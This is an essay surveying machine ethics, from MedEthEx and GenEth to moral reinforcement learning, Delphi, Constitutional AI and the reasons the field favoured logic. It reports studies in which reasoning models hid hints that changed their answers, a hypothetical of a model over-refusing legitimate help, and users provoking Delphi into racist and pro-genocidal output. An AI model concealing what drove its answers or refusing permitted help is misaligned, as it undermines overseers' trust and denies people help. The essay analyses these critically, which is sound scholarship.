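Their next program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker whether to accept a competent adult patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scores both options on non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, as in the case of the religious patient who refused an antibiotic. Adding up those scores gave the wrong answer, so MedEthEx learns how to combine them from cases that ethicists agree on. Anderson and colleagues took this approach from John Rawls, who proposed moving back and forth between principles and judgments about cases, revising them until they fit together.

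They trained the program on four cases. Each number below is the right option's score on a duty minus the other option's score.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic for a probably fatal infection, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
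| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because he is resigned to being an outcast | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

Giving the duties different weights would not solve the problem. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be positive weights for the three duties, in the order of the table. The chemotherapy case requires 2*a* + 2*b* > 2*c*, so *a* + *b* > *c*. The antibiotic case requires 3*c* > 4(*a* + *b*). But the first condition makes 4(*a* + *b*) greater than 4*c*, so it cannot be less than 3*c*.

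MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming. It starts with a rule that ranks every option above every other, then raises the minimum differences the rule requires until it no longer gives a wrong verdict in any training case. When one rule cannot cover all the right verdicts, the program adds another. In the result, one option is preferable to the other if the differences in its favour meet at least one of these conditions:

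- Autonomy is at least 3.
- Non-maleficence is at least −1, beneficence at least −3 and autonomy at least −1.
- Non-maleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least −2.
- Beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least −2.

In plain words, the health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Otherwise the worker should accept it. The four training cases are enough to determine the answer in all 18 cases the scoring allows. The worker accepts all nine fully autonomous refusals and two of the others, and tries again in the remaining seven.

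The principle is plausible, and it is consistent with Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. But the user has to tell the program whether a refusal is fully autonomous, which is often the hardest question. If a doctor mistook the religious patient's conviction for an irrational fear, the autonomy difference would fall from 3 to 2, and MedEthEx would recommend trying again.

### GenEth and its test

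*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method so that ethicists don't have to start from a fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, says which features matter and to what degree, and identifies the right option. The program infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale.

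One set of cases concerns when a car should take control from its driver. In the first, the driver changes to a clear lane to avoid an object, and the car should not take over. From this the program learns not to choose the option that shows less respect for the driver's autonomy. In the second, the driver keeps drifting out of his lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The program then adds a rule in favour of staying in lane. After six cases it has five alternative rules. One favours staying in lane, another avoiding collisions, and a third preventing harm to people. The fourth favours keeping to the speed limit unless this would increase the danger to someone, for example when the driver is taking a passenger to hospital. The fifth mostly covers cases where there is no good reason to overrule the driver.

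These rules can contradict one another because they have no order of priority. Suppose a bale of hay blocks the road and the next lane is clear. The lane rule ranks hitting the bale above swerving, and the collision rule ranks them the other way round. An ethicist could fix this by adding the case to the training set, and Anderson and Anderson expect further cases to refine the principle.

In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. The GenEth paper mentions 28 questions in each of the four areas, but 140 answers from five people means 28 questions in total. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that person's answers, the figure falls to 95 of 112, or 85%.

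About 60% of the questions were also training cases, so the overall figure probably overstates how well GenEth handles new ones. Still, a majority of the ethicists sided with the program on every question, which suggests that ethicists agree on many such cases. They disagreed with it most often about refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson present all three programs as machine ethics.

### Moral rewards

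In reinforcement learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation to get the highest expected total reward. These choices make up its policy, which designers can try to make ethical by adding moral considerations to the reward.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) tested this on a small grid in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Two agents are heading for their goals, and one finds litter in its way. It can throw the litter at the other agent or carry it to a bin. Suppose reaching the goal earns 20 points and each step loses 1, and the trip takes four steps if the agent throws the litter but ten if it uses the bin. Throwing then earns 16 points and using the bin earns 10, so a program trained on these points alone will learn to throw the litter.

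A designer can add a second reward of −1 for hitting the other agent, multiplied by a weight *w*. Throwing the litter then earns 16 − *w*, so the program learns to use the bin only if *w* is greater than 6. At *w* = 5, it still throws the litter and takes the penalty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method calculates a weight large enough to make the ethical policy the best one. In their game, the agent learned to take the litter to the bin and still reach its goal.

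Their 2026 work instead ranks several values and gives each its own reward. The program maximises the reward for the highest value first, then the next. If the litter game ranked not hitting others above speed, its designer would not need to choose *w*. But then no saving of time could justify even a tiny increase in the risk of a hit. The aircraft that ranks its concerns has the same limitation.

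Designers can also have a program infer the reward from examples of good behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues (2019) did this with demonstrations in which Pac-Man did not eat ghosts. The ordinary game gives 200 points for eating a frightened ghost, but the inferred reward was −0.97 for eating a ghost and about 0.003 for eating a dot. The program learned one policy from this reward and another from the ordinary points, and a third component chose between them at each moment. Pac-Man either avoided eating ghosts or scored more points, depending on how the researchers set the trade-off between the two rewards.

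### What a reward number can represent

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask what numerical rewards mean in moral terms. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies concepts such as "right", "good" and "reason" without assuming a particular theory of ethics. A reward of −5 cannot mean "wrong", because rewards come in degrees and right and wrong do not. An action is right or wrong only indirectly, depending on whether it belongs to the best policy. The reward could instead represent how good the action is in some respect, or a reason for or against it.

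Most actions have several reasons for and against them. Suppose someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner sees a child drowning on the way. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters and helps explain why the friend deserves an apology. If a designer assigns 100 to saving the child and −5 to breaking the promise, the program learns from the total, 95. It can learn from this number to save the child, but not that breaking the promise counted against doing so.

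This objection is weaker against a utilitarian, who thinks that actions are good in only one respect. A designer could also record the separate amounts before adding them. Knoks and Slavkovik therefore prefer Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' separate rewards, but object to the fixed ranking because a consideration's importance can vary from case to case. A promise that matters less than saving a drowning child might matter more than a small benefit to the same child. They also object that the ranking includes the agent's own goal among the ethical values. The goal can never rank first, but it can rank above some ethical values, so the agent may learn to put its own success before them.

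They make the stronger claim that there is no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral or immoral, because the inferred reward mixes game points with moral penalties. This seems to go too far, since anyone who thinks eating ghosts is wrong can check whether Pac-Man ate any. Their point does show why the program could not give a useful justification for its behaviour, since it could at most report that the behaviour maximised the reward.

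An example from Abel and colleagues (2016) shows how much can depend on the size of the rewards. Like HERA's robot, their agent doesn't know whether it should bake people a cake or kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing three people earns 3 if killing is ethical. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing, and the agent can ask a companion without penalty. Asking first then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, compared with 1.5 for killing at once and 0.5 for baking at once.

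Abel and colleagues call it sensible for the agent to ask first. But without a companion to ask, the agent would kill three people, because the designers assigned killing a higher value if it turned out to be right. Knoks and Slavkovik add that even the agent that asks will kill if told that killing is ethical, and that this would be right by the example's own standard.

Knoks and Slavkovik place such work in the overlap between machine ethics and value alignment. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe theirs as value alignment.

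### Delphi

Delphi learned directly from people's moral judgments. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built it by further training UNICORN, a language model for answering common-sense questions, on the Commonsense Norm Bank, their collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. Many of the situations came from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

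Delphi's answers can change with small details. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. The revised account, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, reports how often several models matched the crowdworkers' judgments on examples held back from training:

| Model | Matching judgments |
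|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8% |
| GPT-3, given examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4, given no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3, given no examples | 60.2% |

Delphi had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection as the test. It scored 86.9% with only 0.1% of the training examples, so part of its lead over GPT-4 may come from having learned the kind of answer counted as correct on the test. The percentages also measure only agreement with the crowdworkers, most of whom were educated white Americans, not whether those people were right.

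The public demonstration received more than four million queries and soon revealed other problems. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children as okay but spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal statements, and the website carried a disclaimer within days.

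Delphi also had trouble judging illegal acts. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes Delphi's developers saying that being in a hurry should never make running a red light acceptable. Forbidding all illegal acts would not solve this, because many people would excuse running the light in an emergency. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi had pervasive biases and limited awareness of other cultures.

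### Predicting judgments and making them

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy would not remove the main problem. Jiang and colleagues had called Delphi a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right. But when asked about helping a friend spread fake news, Delphi answers "it's bad", which is a moral judgment. Talat and colleagues conclude that Delphi is therefore a normative system, one that tells people how to behave.

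They add that average opinion is a poor substitute for ethics, because people develop moral views through debate and by rejecting accepted norms. Suppose 60 of 100 people think an act is acceptable and 40 think it is wrong. A well-trained model could estimate those proportions correctly, but if it outputs only the most likely answer, that answer will always be "it's okay", and the user won't learn that 40 people disagreed or why.

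*A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the critique, points out a related tension: a good description of a society should include conflicting opinions, but a system that gives verdicts cannot endorse them all. It also notes that the data mix moral judgments with other kinds. For instance, Delphi calls drinking soy milk "bad" for someone allergic to soy, although this is unwise rather than immoral.

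Jiang and colleagues answer some of this in their revised account. They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgments of US participants, and say that publishing the data does not mean they endorse every judgment in it. They defend learning from many people partly because it leaves less room for researchers' own values, though they accept that complete neutrality may be impossible. They also agree that crowdworkers share prejudices, and propose correcting these with principles of justice. Rawls held a similar view, that ethical theory has to "work from both ends".

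This reply is more convincing for the data than for the model's uses. A researcher could report that most participants would call an act rude without calling it rude herself. But Jiang and colleagues also recommend using Delphi inside other AI systems, and researchers have used it to steer reinforcement learning agents towards social norms. In these uses, Delphi's predictions help determine what a machine does, so Talat and colleagues' objection applies. By proposing to add principles of justice, the developers partly concede the point, because someone has to choose those principles. They called the project machine ethics in their 2021 paper, while the 2025 version uses the term "machine morality".

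### Principles written in ordinary language

Developers of chatbots can also start with written principles, without translating them into logic. Bai and colleagues (2022) describe one way of doing this in *Constitutional AI*, from the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a user asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing:

1. The model drafts an answer, which might contain instructions.
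2. It criticises the draft in the light of a written principle, such as one about avoiding harm, and rewrites it.
3. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers.
4. The model then compares pairs of answers by the written principles, and the developers turn its choices into rewards for further training.

In the fourth step, the model takes over much of the work of human raters. People still write the principles, but the model's interpretation of them determines what it learns. If it wrongly treats every question about a partner's phone as spying, it may learn to refuse to help a woman find out whether her partner is tracking her phone.

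Anthropic's early constitution was mainly a list of separate principles. The January 2026 version explains the reasons for them at length and relies more on the model's judgment, but keeps a few absolute prohibitions. OpenAI made a similar change in October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of that intent, but OpenAI thinks more capable models need to use judgment when instructions don't cover a situation.

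Suppose a care home's manager tells an assistant to archive all the day's messages, and one of them is a pharmacist's warning about a wrong dose. The manager probably didn't mean to include an urgent warning. Writing a rule for this message would be easy, but nobody could write one for every message that might matter. A virtue ethicist would recognise the problem, because practical wisdom includes noticing that this message is different from the others.

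These documents are top-down, but the link between their principles and the model's behaviour is learned. It can be proved that the four-line program for the refused tablet will notify the nurse whenever its three facts hold. There is no comparable proof for a sentence in a constitution, so a developer has to test whether the model applies it as intended. Both companies usually call this work alignment or shaping a model's behaviour, rather than machine ethics, although much of it concerns how a machine should weigh moral considerations.

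### Testing a model's moral reasoning

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They found that researchers mainly tested whether models could match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios, and warned that this may not assess the reasoning a model needs when it gives people moral advice or acts on its own.

A model can match a verdict for a bad reason. In the antibiotic case, it might output "accept the refusal" because the patient gave religious grounds, or because it recommends accepting every refusal. Changing one detail at a time would help to tell these explanations apart. The answer should change if the patient refuses because of a false rumour, but not if only his name is different.

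In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, however the question was worded. A model with this bias might say no both when asked whether a doctor should break a patient's confidence and when asked whether the doctor should keep it. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Comparisons between versions of a model suggested that these biases came from the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

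These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for those in use at the end of 2026. The method would still be useful, because a newer model could match nearly every human verdict on a standard list but change its answer when someone rephrased the question.

### A language model that writes the facts

A language model can also translate descriptions of a situation into the input that symbolic programs need. For example, a person must turn a situation into a maxim before Singh's Kantian prover can decide anything. In the refused-tablet case, a carer might write, "He pushed it away again. He thinks it's a sweet, and the doctor says he could have a seizure without it." A language model could translate this note into the program's three facts: the resident has refused, missing the tablet will cause severe harm, and he does not understand what the tablet is for. The logical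 rule would then determine that the robot should notify the nurse.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2024) built a system with a similar division of labour in *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement*. A language model explains why a described act breaks a moral norm, and a logical solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the explanation. If a step is missing, the language model tries to supply it, and the system removes statements that the proof does not need. The resulting explanations were better than those the language model gave by itself. Louise Dennis, a co-author, also worked on the aircraft that ranks ethical concerns, but the paper describes its task as ethical natural language inference, working out what follows from sentences about moral situations.

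The solver can show that a conclusion follows from the translated facts, but not that the translation is right. The carer wrote that the resident "could" have a seizure, but the language model translated this to say that missing the tablet "will" cause severe harm. Even if the risk were one in a thousand, the robot would call the nurse, because the translation treats the harm as certain. Asking the carer to confirm the three facts would catch many such mistakes, but she would also have to decide how likely a seizure must be before the robot should override the refusal.

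## Why logic became the usual method, and whether the reasons hold

Designers can use a language model to supply the facts about a refused tablet and still have a logical rule decide what the robot should do. Researchers have offered several arguments for using logic this way, but the preference may also have causes that nobody would offer as an argument. A consideration explains the preference if it led researchers to choose logic, and justifies it if it makes logic the better choice. If a researcher uses logic because her supervisor taught it, that explains her choice but doesn't justify it. An advantage that people noticed only after building their systems would justify using logic, but it wouldn't explain why they chose it.

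### Moral theories as sets of rules

The most obvious argument is that logic fits the subject:

1. A moral theory consists of rules, or someone can restate it as rules.
2. Logic can express those rules without losing anything that matters morally.
3. Logic is therefore a suitable way to give a machine a moral theory.

The resemblance between duties and computer code probably did attract researchers to logic. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, points out that a duty of the form "if X, do Y" looks very much like a line of code, and that 22 of the 50 systems in Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey use some deontological ethics. But 33 of the 50 use some logic, so at least 11 of the logical systems contain no deontology, and the resemblance cannot be the whole explanation. A utilitarian principle is also a rule, though, and a programmer can write "choose the action with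 the best total" as easily as "never lie".

Particularists reject the first premise because they doubt that principles capture morality. Many virtue ethicists reject it because they think no finite list of rules could tell someone without practical wisdom what a wise person would do, a claim known as the uncodifiability of virtue. For example, a new carer might have a thick handbook on refused medicine that covers pain, confusion, religion and fear of needles, but not a man who refuses his tablet because it makes him drowsy and his son is about to phone. An experienced carer would bring the tablet back after the call. The publisher could add a rule about phone calls, but someone else would then refuse for a reason the new edition doesn't cover. Even a complete handbook might not satisfy these critics, because a carer who looked up every answer would seem to lack something that a good carer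 has.

A defender of top-down methods can concede much of this and still recommend them where people largely agree on the answers. For example, a pharmacy robot does not need wisdom to follow the rule that it must never hand one customer's prescription to another. Explicit rules make the robot's behaviour easier to predict and its decisions easier to examine, and people could still decide the hard cases themselves. When two principles conflict, designers can weight them by their own considered judgment, as people do when their duties conflict.

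This defence fails if neither the machine nor anyone watching it notices that a case is no longer easy. The man in room 6 looks like any other competent adult who has refused a tablet. A robot that follows the ordinary rule accepts his refusal, and he misses his dose.

### Learning honesty from an exemplar

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, offer a more direct reply by formalising part of virtue ethics. They follow the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who holds that people learn moral words by reference to people they admire. Someone can use the word "water" correctly without knowing any chemistry, because they know which stuff the word picks out. In the same way, a child can learn what honesty is from an honest aunt without hearing a definition. The model uses the same calculus as the work on double effect and has four steps:

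- The learner admires another agent's past action if the action pleased the learner and the learner believes that its total utility was positive.
- Once this has happened a set number of times, the other agent counts as an exemplar.
- The learner observes the exemplar in several situations and looks for what they have in common. If the exemplar is truthful with Jack and with Jill, the learner infers that the exemplar is truthful with anyone.
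- The learner adopts that trait and acts on it.

The third step can use anti-unification, which compares several expressions and puts a variable wherever they differ. For example, "hungry(Jack)" and "hungry(Jill)" become "hungry(*x*)". Two examples can be enough, which fits how people sometimes learn a virtue from one or two striking cases.

In the simulation, a seller at a market has one new item and one old one, and truthfully describes the condition of both. A second agent, which already treats the seller as an exemplar, observes this. When someone asks the second agent about a different item, it also answers truthfully. The prover took 3.6 seconds.

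The details weaken this already modest result. The learner acquires the trait of stating a fact about an item if it believes the fact and also believes that stating it has positive utility. An agent selling a cracked vase could therefore leave out the crack if the lost sale outweighed the buyer's gain. Without the utility condition, the learner would be truthful with anyone who asked, including a murderer looking for his victim. The definition of a virtue also contains a mistake. The text describes a virtue as a trait that enough virtuous agents share, but the formula counts agents of any kind, so queue-jumping would be a virtue if enough agents did it.

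Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled where the utilities come from and that their model does not account for uncertainty. They do show that one way people acquire a trait can be formalised. But the critics' claim was about practical wisdom, which includes knowing when honesty matters less than saving a life, and no step in the model provides that.

Even when a theory consists of rules, translating it into logic can lose something. Ross thought that the weight of a duty varies from case to case, and the Andersons had to score duties with numbers before MedEthEx could learn a logical principle. Charisi and colleagues add that designers who implement a single theory assume it will never give conflicting instructions. The fit between ethical theories and logic is a good explanation of why so many people tried logic, and it justifies their choice in settings like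 the pharmacy, where someone can list the relevant considerations in advance and nobody has to weigh them again in each case.

### Reasons that people can inspect

Machine ethicists often want a machine to give reasons for its answer as well as get it right. Susan Leigh Anderson, for example, expects it to justify its behaviour by a principle that people find acceptable. A logical derivation helps because it lists every premise and step, so a person can check how the verdict follows from them.

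However, a derivation does not justify its premises. Suppose a care robot works from two rules: people over 85 do not understand their treatment, and the robot should override a refusal by anyone who does not understand their treatment. Mrs Hall is 87, so the robot should override her refusal. The inference is valid, but the first rule is a prejudice. The best defence of logic here is that Mrs Hall's family can find that rule and demand its removal. They could not do this if a neural network had learned the same prejudice from the care home's records.

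More data would not justify the premises either. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish two senses of "values", what people happen to prefer and the principles someone can reasonably defend, and argue that we learn about them in different ways. So a survey of carers' preferences would not be enough to defend the rule about age.

A proof can also leave out the reasons people care about. Singh's prover, for instance, permitted lying to the murderer without using Korsgaard's reasoning.

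Language models have weakened this argument for logic, because they can write out reasons in ordinary language that Mrs Hall's family could read. But it is hard to know whether those reasons affected the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time.

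Something similar could happen on a hospital ward. Suppose a junior doctor asks a model whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, and adds that the consultant wants to go ahead. The model might switch to recommending treatment and justify this by the patient's welfare, without mentioning the consultant.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a more encouraging result the same year in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was too complicated for models to use without written reasoning, that reasoning nearly always showed them working through it. The two results are compatible, because written reasoning seems to be a better guide when a model needs it to reach the answer than when the model could have answered at once. Models can answer many moral questions at once, for example by producing "accept the refusal" without any intermediate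 steps. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may have changed.

In *Machine Ethics: The Creation of a Virtuous Machine*, Akrout and Steinbauer (2020) propose training a system on its stated reasons so that those reasons affect its decisions. The system first produces a decision and the features that explain it. Its developers then add these explanations to the data and train it again. Akrout and Steinbauer compare this to a parent who tells a child "don't do that because you may hurt someone" instead of just "don't do that". An inspector could then show a self-driving car the same image with a different explanatory context and see whether its decision changed. But the paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear whether such a system would rely on the reasons or only become better at producing them.

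In a purely logical program, the derivation produces the verdict, so this doubt does not arise. If a language model supplies the facts, the derivation explains only the last step. The wish for inspectable reasons helps explain why early researchers chose logic, since some of them stated it as a goal. It also justifies using logic where people need to challenge a decision, provided they can understand the premises and have some way to get them changed.

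### Proofs, sensors and the word "harm"

Before anyone uses a dangerous machine, its designers need evidence that they can trust it. A proof like the one about the aircraft that ranks concerns can provide that evidence, but only if the rules are precise. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer logic.

This explains the early preference better for some groups than for others. Bringsjord and his colleagues wanted provably permissible actions as early as 2005. But in 2017 Charisi and colleagues wrote that researchers had only recently begun to apply formal verification to ethical questions. Many logical systems already existed by then.

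The argument's main weakness is that the model can differ from the world. Stenseke notes that a machine can apply "if X, do Y" almost instantly if someone has stored the right response to every input. But the machine must also recognise X whenever it occurs, and Y must be the right response every time. In a self-driving car, engineers can translate much of the rule "do not harm others" into avoiding collisions. A robot in a classroom could harm a child by reading out her low mark, by handing her a small toy that she swallows, or by always choosing somebody else to answer, and no sensor detects all of these. The robot might obey the rule most reliably by doing nothing. Words such as "generous" and "selfish" are even harder to translate, because they both describe and judge behaviour.

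A true-or-false proposition also needs a cut-off, so a tiny change in a measurement can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) uses degrees of compliance instead. Each norm has a score that falls below zero when the machine violates the norm. A filter then adjusts the machine's planned action, trading off the size of the adjustment against the weighted total of the violations.

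Suppose a robot plans to pass a resident at 1 metre per second, and a norm sets a limit of 0.6. The filter picks the speed *u* that minimises (*u* − 1)² + *k* × (the amount by which *u* exceeds 0.6), where *k* is the strength of the correction. With *k* = 0.8, the robot slows to 0.6. With *k* = 0.4, it slows only to 0.8 and still breaks the limit. The method connects norms to control software more smoothly than a cut-off does, but someone has to choose both the limit and *k*. For a firm prohibition, *k* has to be large enough.

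People also have to choose the norms. Charisi and colleagues object that engineers who pick principles are settling long-standing philosophical disputes ad hoc. Governments could make some of these choices instead. Germany's transport ministry, for instance, announced plans for a policy that cars should damage property rather than injure people, and should not classify people by features such as age or size.

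Besides using logic, designers can specify what a machine should do with example scenarios that test particular ethical choices, or with a statistical standard that the machine must meet across a large set of test cases. Such tests are less exhaustive than a proof, but they can include the real camera and microphone. Charisi and colleagues suggest combining methods, with a fixed policy for decisions that could lead to a death and learned preferences for decisions about autonomy. The refused tablet is hard to fit into this scheme because it may involve both kinds of decision.

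Even if designers can formalise a norm, it may be better if they don't. For example, a hospital might reasonably decide that a nurse should judge each refusal, even if a program could apply the written policy perfectly. In *Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems*, Poszler, Portmann and Lütge (2024) asked experts in AI, cognitive science and philosophy whether to formalise ethical principles, and how. They observe that existing work mainly concerns technical implementation and leaves many ethical and social questions open.

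The possibility of proof therefore justifies using logic for norms like "never give more than three reminders", where the facts are easy to check and the wording leaves little to interpret. It is a much weaker reason to use logic for "never harm a resident", because a proof about harm is only as reliable as the software that detects harm.

### The cost of finding the best plan

A machine must also reach its decision in time. Stenseke (2022) gives the examples of a car avoiding a collision and a robotic surgeon operating on a patient in critical care. Many machine ethicists assume that rules have an advantage here because following a rule takes less calculation than comparing consequences. The 2023 paper examines this assumption using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size.

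Suppose a robot can respond to a refusal in four ways: offer a drink, remind the resident, phone his daughter or notify the nurse. It may combine these actions but not repeat any. For simplicity, suppose it also has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of any plan in a single step. The robot cannot add up the values of the separate actions, because a drink might make the reminder unnecessary. To be sure of finding the best plan, it has to check every combination. There are four plans with one action, six with two, four with three and one with all four, for a total of 15. If the order matters, because the resident would resent the robot phoning his daughter before speaking to him, there are 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 plans.

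Stenseke gives these totals for four actions. The same method produces much larger totals when the robot has more possible actions, as the next table shows for a computer that checks a million plans a second.

| Possible actions | Combinations | Ordered plans | Time to check every ordered plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | Less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | About 10 seconds |
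| 15 | 32,767 | About 3.55 trillion | About 41 days |

A real robot has no oracle, so it would also have to predict what each plan leads to.

By comparison, a robot that only has to avoid forbidden actions can check the steps of a plan one at a time. Stenseke cites results by Lindner and colleagues (2020) that are consistent with this. They found that the time needed to decide whether a plan is permissible grows in proportion to the size of the problem under a simple form of deontology, while the same question is PSPACE-complete under utilitarianism. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method that works for all of them.

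But the saving depends on the rules being simple, and more expressive logics lose it. Bringsjord and colleagues used the logic of "seeing to it that" for their hospital robots. No program can determine in every case whether a set of statements in the deontic version of this logic is consistent. Defeasible deontic logic, which the Pac-Man supervisor uses, can be fast, but only if it is limited to simple statements, their negations, and obligations and permissions about them. Akrout and Steinbauer also think searching through fixed principles becomes impractical for self-driving cars, though they give no calculation.

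Rules that are quick to apply also depend on earlier work that took people a long time. A hospital can write a one-line rule about a dangerous drug because researchers spent years finding out what happens to patients who miss a dose.

Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is right if "perfect" means finding the best option in every possible situation, but it matters less in practice than it may seem to. Most of the results concern the worst case, and a robot with four possible actions can easily check all 64 plans. Similar limits apply to machines that learn, and perhaps to people, who usually settle for a plan that is good enough. Speed is therefore a reason to give a machine a few simple rules, but not an elaborate logic.

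### Few cases and small dilemmas

Researchers may have preferred logic partly for reasons that had little to do with its merits. In the early 2000s, they had few recorded moral judgments on which to train a program. Zhong and colleagues list nine works that draw on surveys of the general public, all from 2018 or later. They also list a 1999 system by McLaren and Ashley that used experts' judgments, so these were available earlier, but experts produce cases slowly. Researchers also had no common test that might have shown another method to be better. Stenseke wrote in 2023 that machine ethics still had no benchmarks. That was perhaps slightly too strong, because researchers could by then score language models on data sets of moral judgments.

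A formula from learning theory, which Stenseke also discusses, shows how much a shortage of cases can matter. To learn a rule that is probably almost right, a program needs about

*n* = (1/ε) × ln(|*H*|/δ)

cases, where |*H*| is the number of rules it considers, ε is the error rate the designer will accept, and δ is the accepted chance of doing worse than that. Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no features, and the designer accepts an error rate of 10% and a 5% chance of failure. If the right rule is a simple list of conditions, each feature must be present, must be absent or does not matter. That gives 3²⁰ possible rules, and 250 cases are enough. If any pattern of verdicts is possible, the number of rules is 2 to the power of 2²⁰, and the formula gives about 7.3 million cases.

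So a researcher with a few dozen cases had good reason to assume that the answer was a short rule. MedEthEx learned its principle from only four cases. The assumption would be bad if the right verdicts depended on a great many exceptions, as particularists expect. Simple models also don't have to be logical. Neither the program trained on the nurse's records nor Guarini's early neural network used logic. A shortage of data therefore helps explain why researchers chose simple methods, but only partly explains why those methods were so often logical.

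Their favourite examples also suited logic. A trolley problem has a few people, some track and two options, so a programmer can describe it in a few dozen formulas, but nobody could describe a day in a care home that way. Charisi and colleagues point out that programmers of symbolic systems have to write down every piece of common sense the system needs, and that reasoning becomes slower as the language becomes more expressive.

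If scarce data caused the preference for logic, researchers should have moved towards learning once data became plentiful, and many did. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, describe logic-based rules as the traditional approach and inferring moral preferences from human behaviour as a more recent one. Delphi is one result of that change. The timing suggests that scarce data was a cause but doesn't prove it, because learning methods were improving throughout AI in the same years.

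Data are now plentiful, so scarcity no longer justifies a general preference for logic, but some areas still lack data. For example, no large record exists of what an aircraft should do when it must land either on a road or among power lines, and collecting one by experiment would be unwise. Even with more data, designers must still make some moral choices. Charisi and colleagues note that someone has to decide which features of a case a learning system will use, and that this can amount to choosing a moral theory. If the records describe only the consequences of each patient's refusal, a program cannot learn from them that the patient's motives mattered.

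### Who counts as a machine ethicist

Logic may look more dominant in machine ethics than it is because of how people define the field. Zhong and colleagues describe it as making machines behave morally "given some ethical theories and rules for the machines to follow". Read strictly, this excludes training a model on human feedback without choosing a theory, although Zhong and colleagues include several learned systems in their survey. The survey also leaves out work on algorithmic fairness and bias. Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent similarly narrows the field when people take "explicit" to mean "written down".

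Definitions like these change which systems a survey counts, even if no researcher changes methods because of them. They could also have influenced the choice of method, for example if reviewers rejected papers that named no moral theory, but evidence of that would have to come from the reviews.

Another claim is that the founders chose logic because of their training. The evidence is mixed. Bringsjord and his colleagues work in a laboratory for AI and reasoning, and have applied versions of one calculus to false beliefs, weakness of will, double effect and then virtue. Govindarajulu and colleagues wanted to give virtue ethics the same formal treatment, and did not argue that it was better for machines than its rivals. It looks as though the group had a powerful tool and kept finding new uses for it. That is a respectable way to do research, but it is weak evidence that the tool suits the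 subject.

The claim is less true of other founders. The Andersons and Armen built JEREMY before MedEthEx, Wallach and Allen were interested in hybrids, and Moor was open to neural networks. Akrout and Steinbauer complain that researchers have neglected virtue ethics because it concerns agents instead of acts. If they are right, the field also favoured moral theories that are easier to write as rules.

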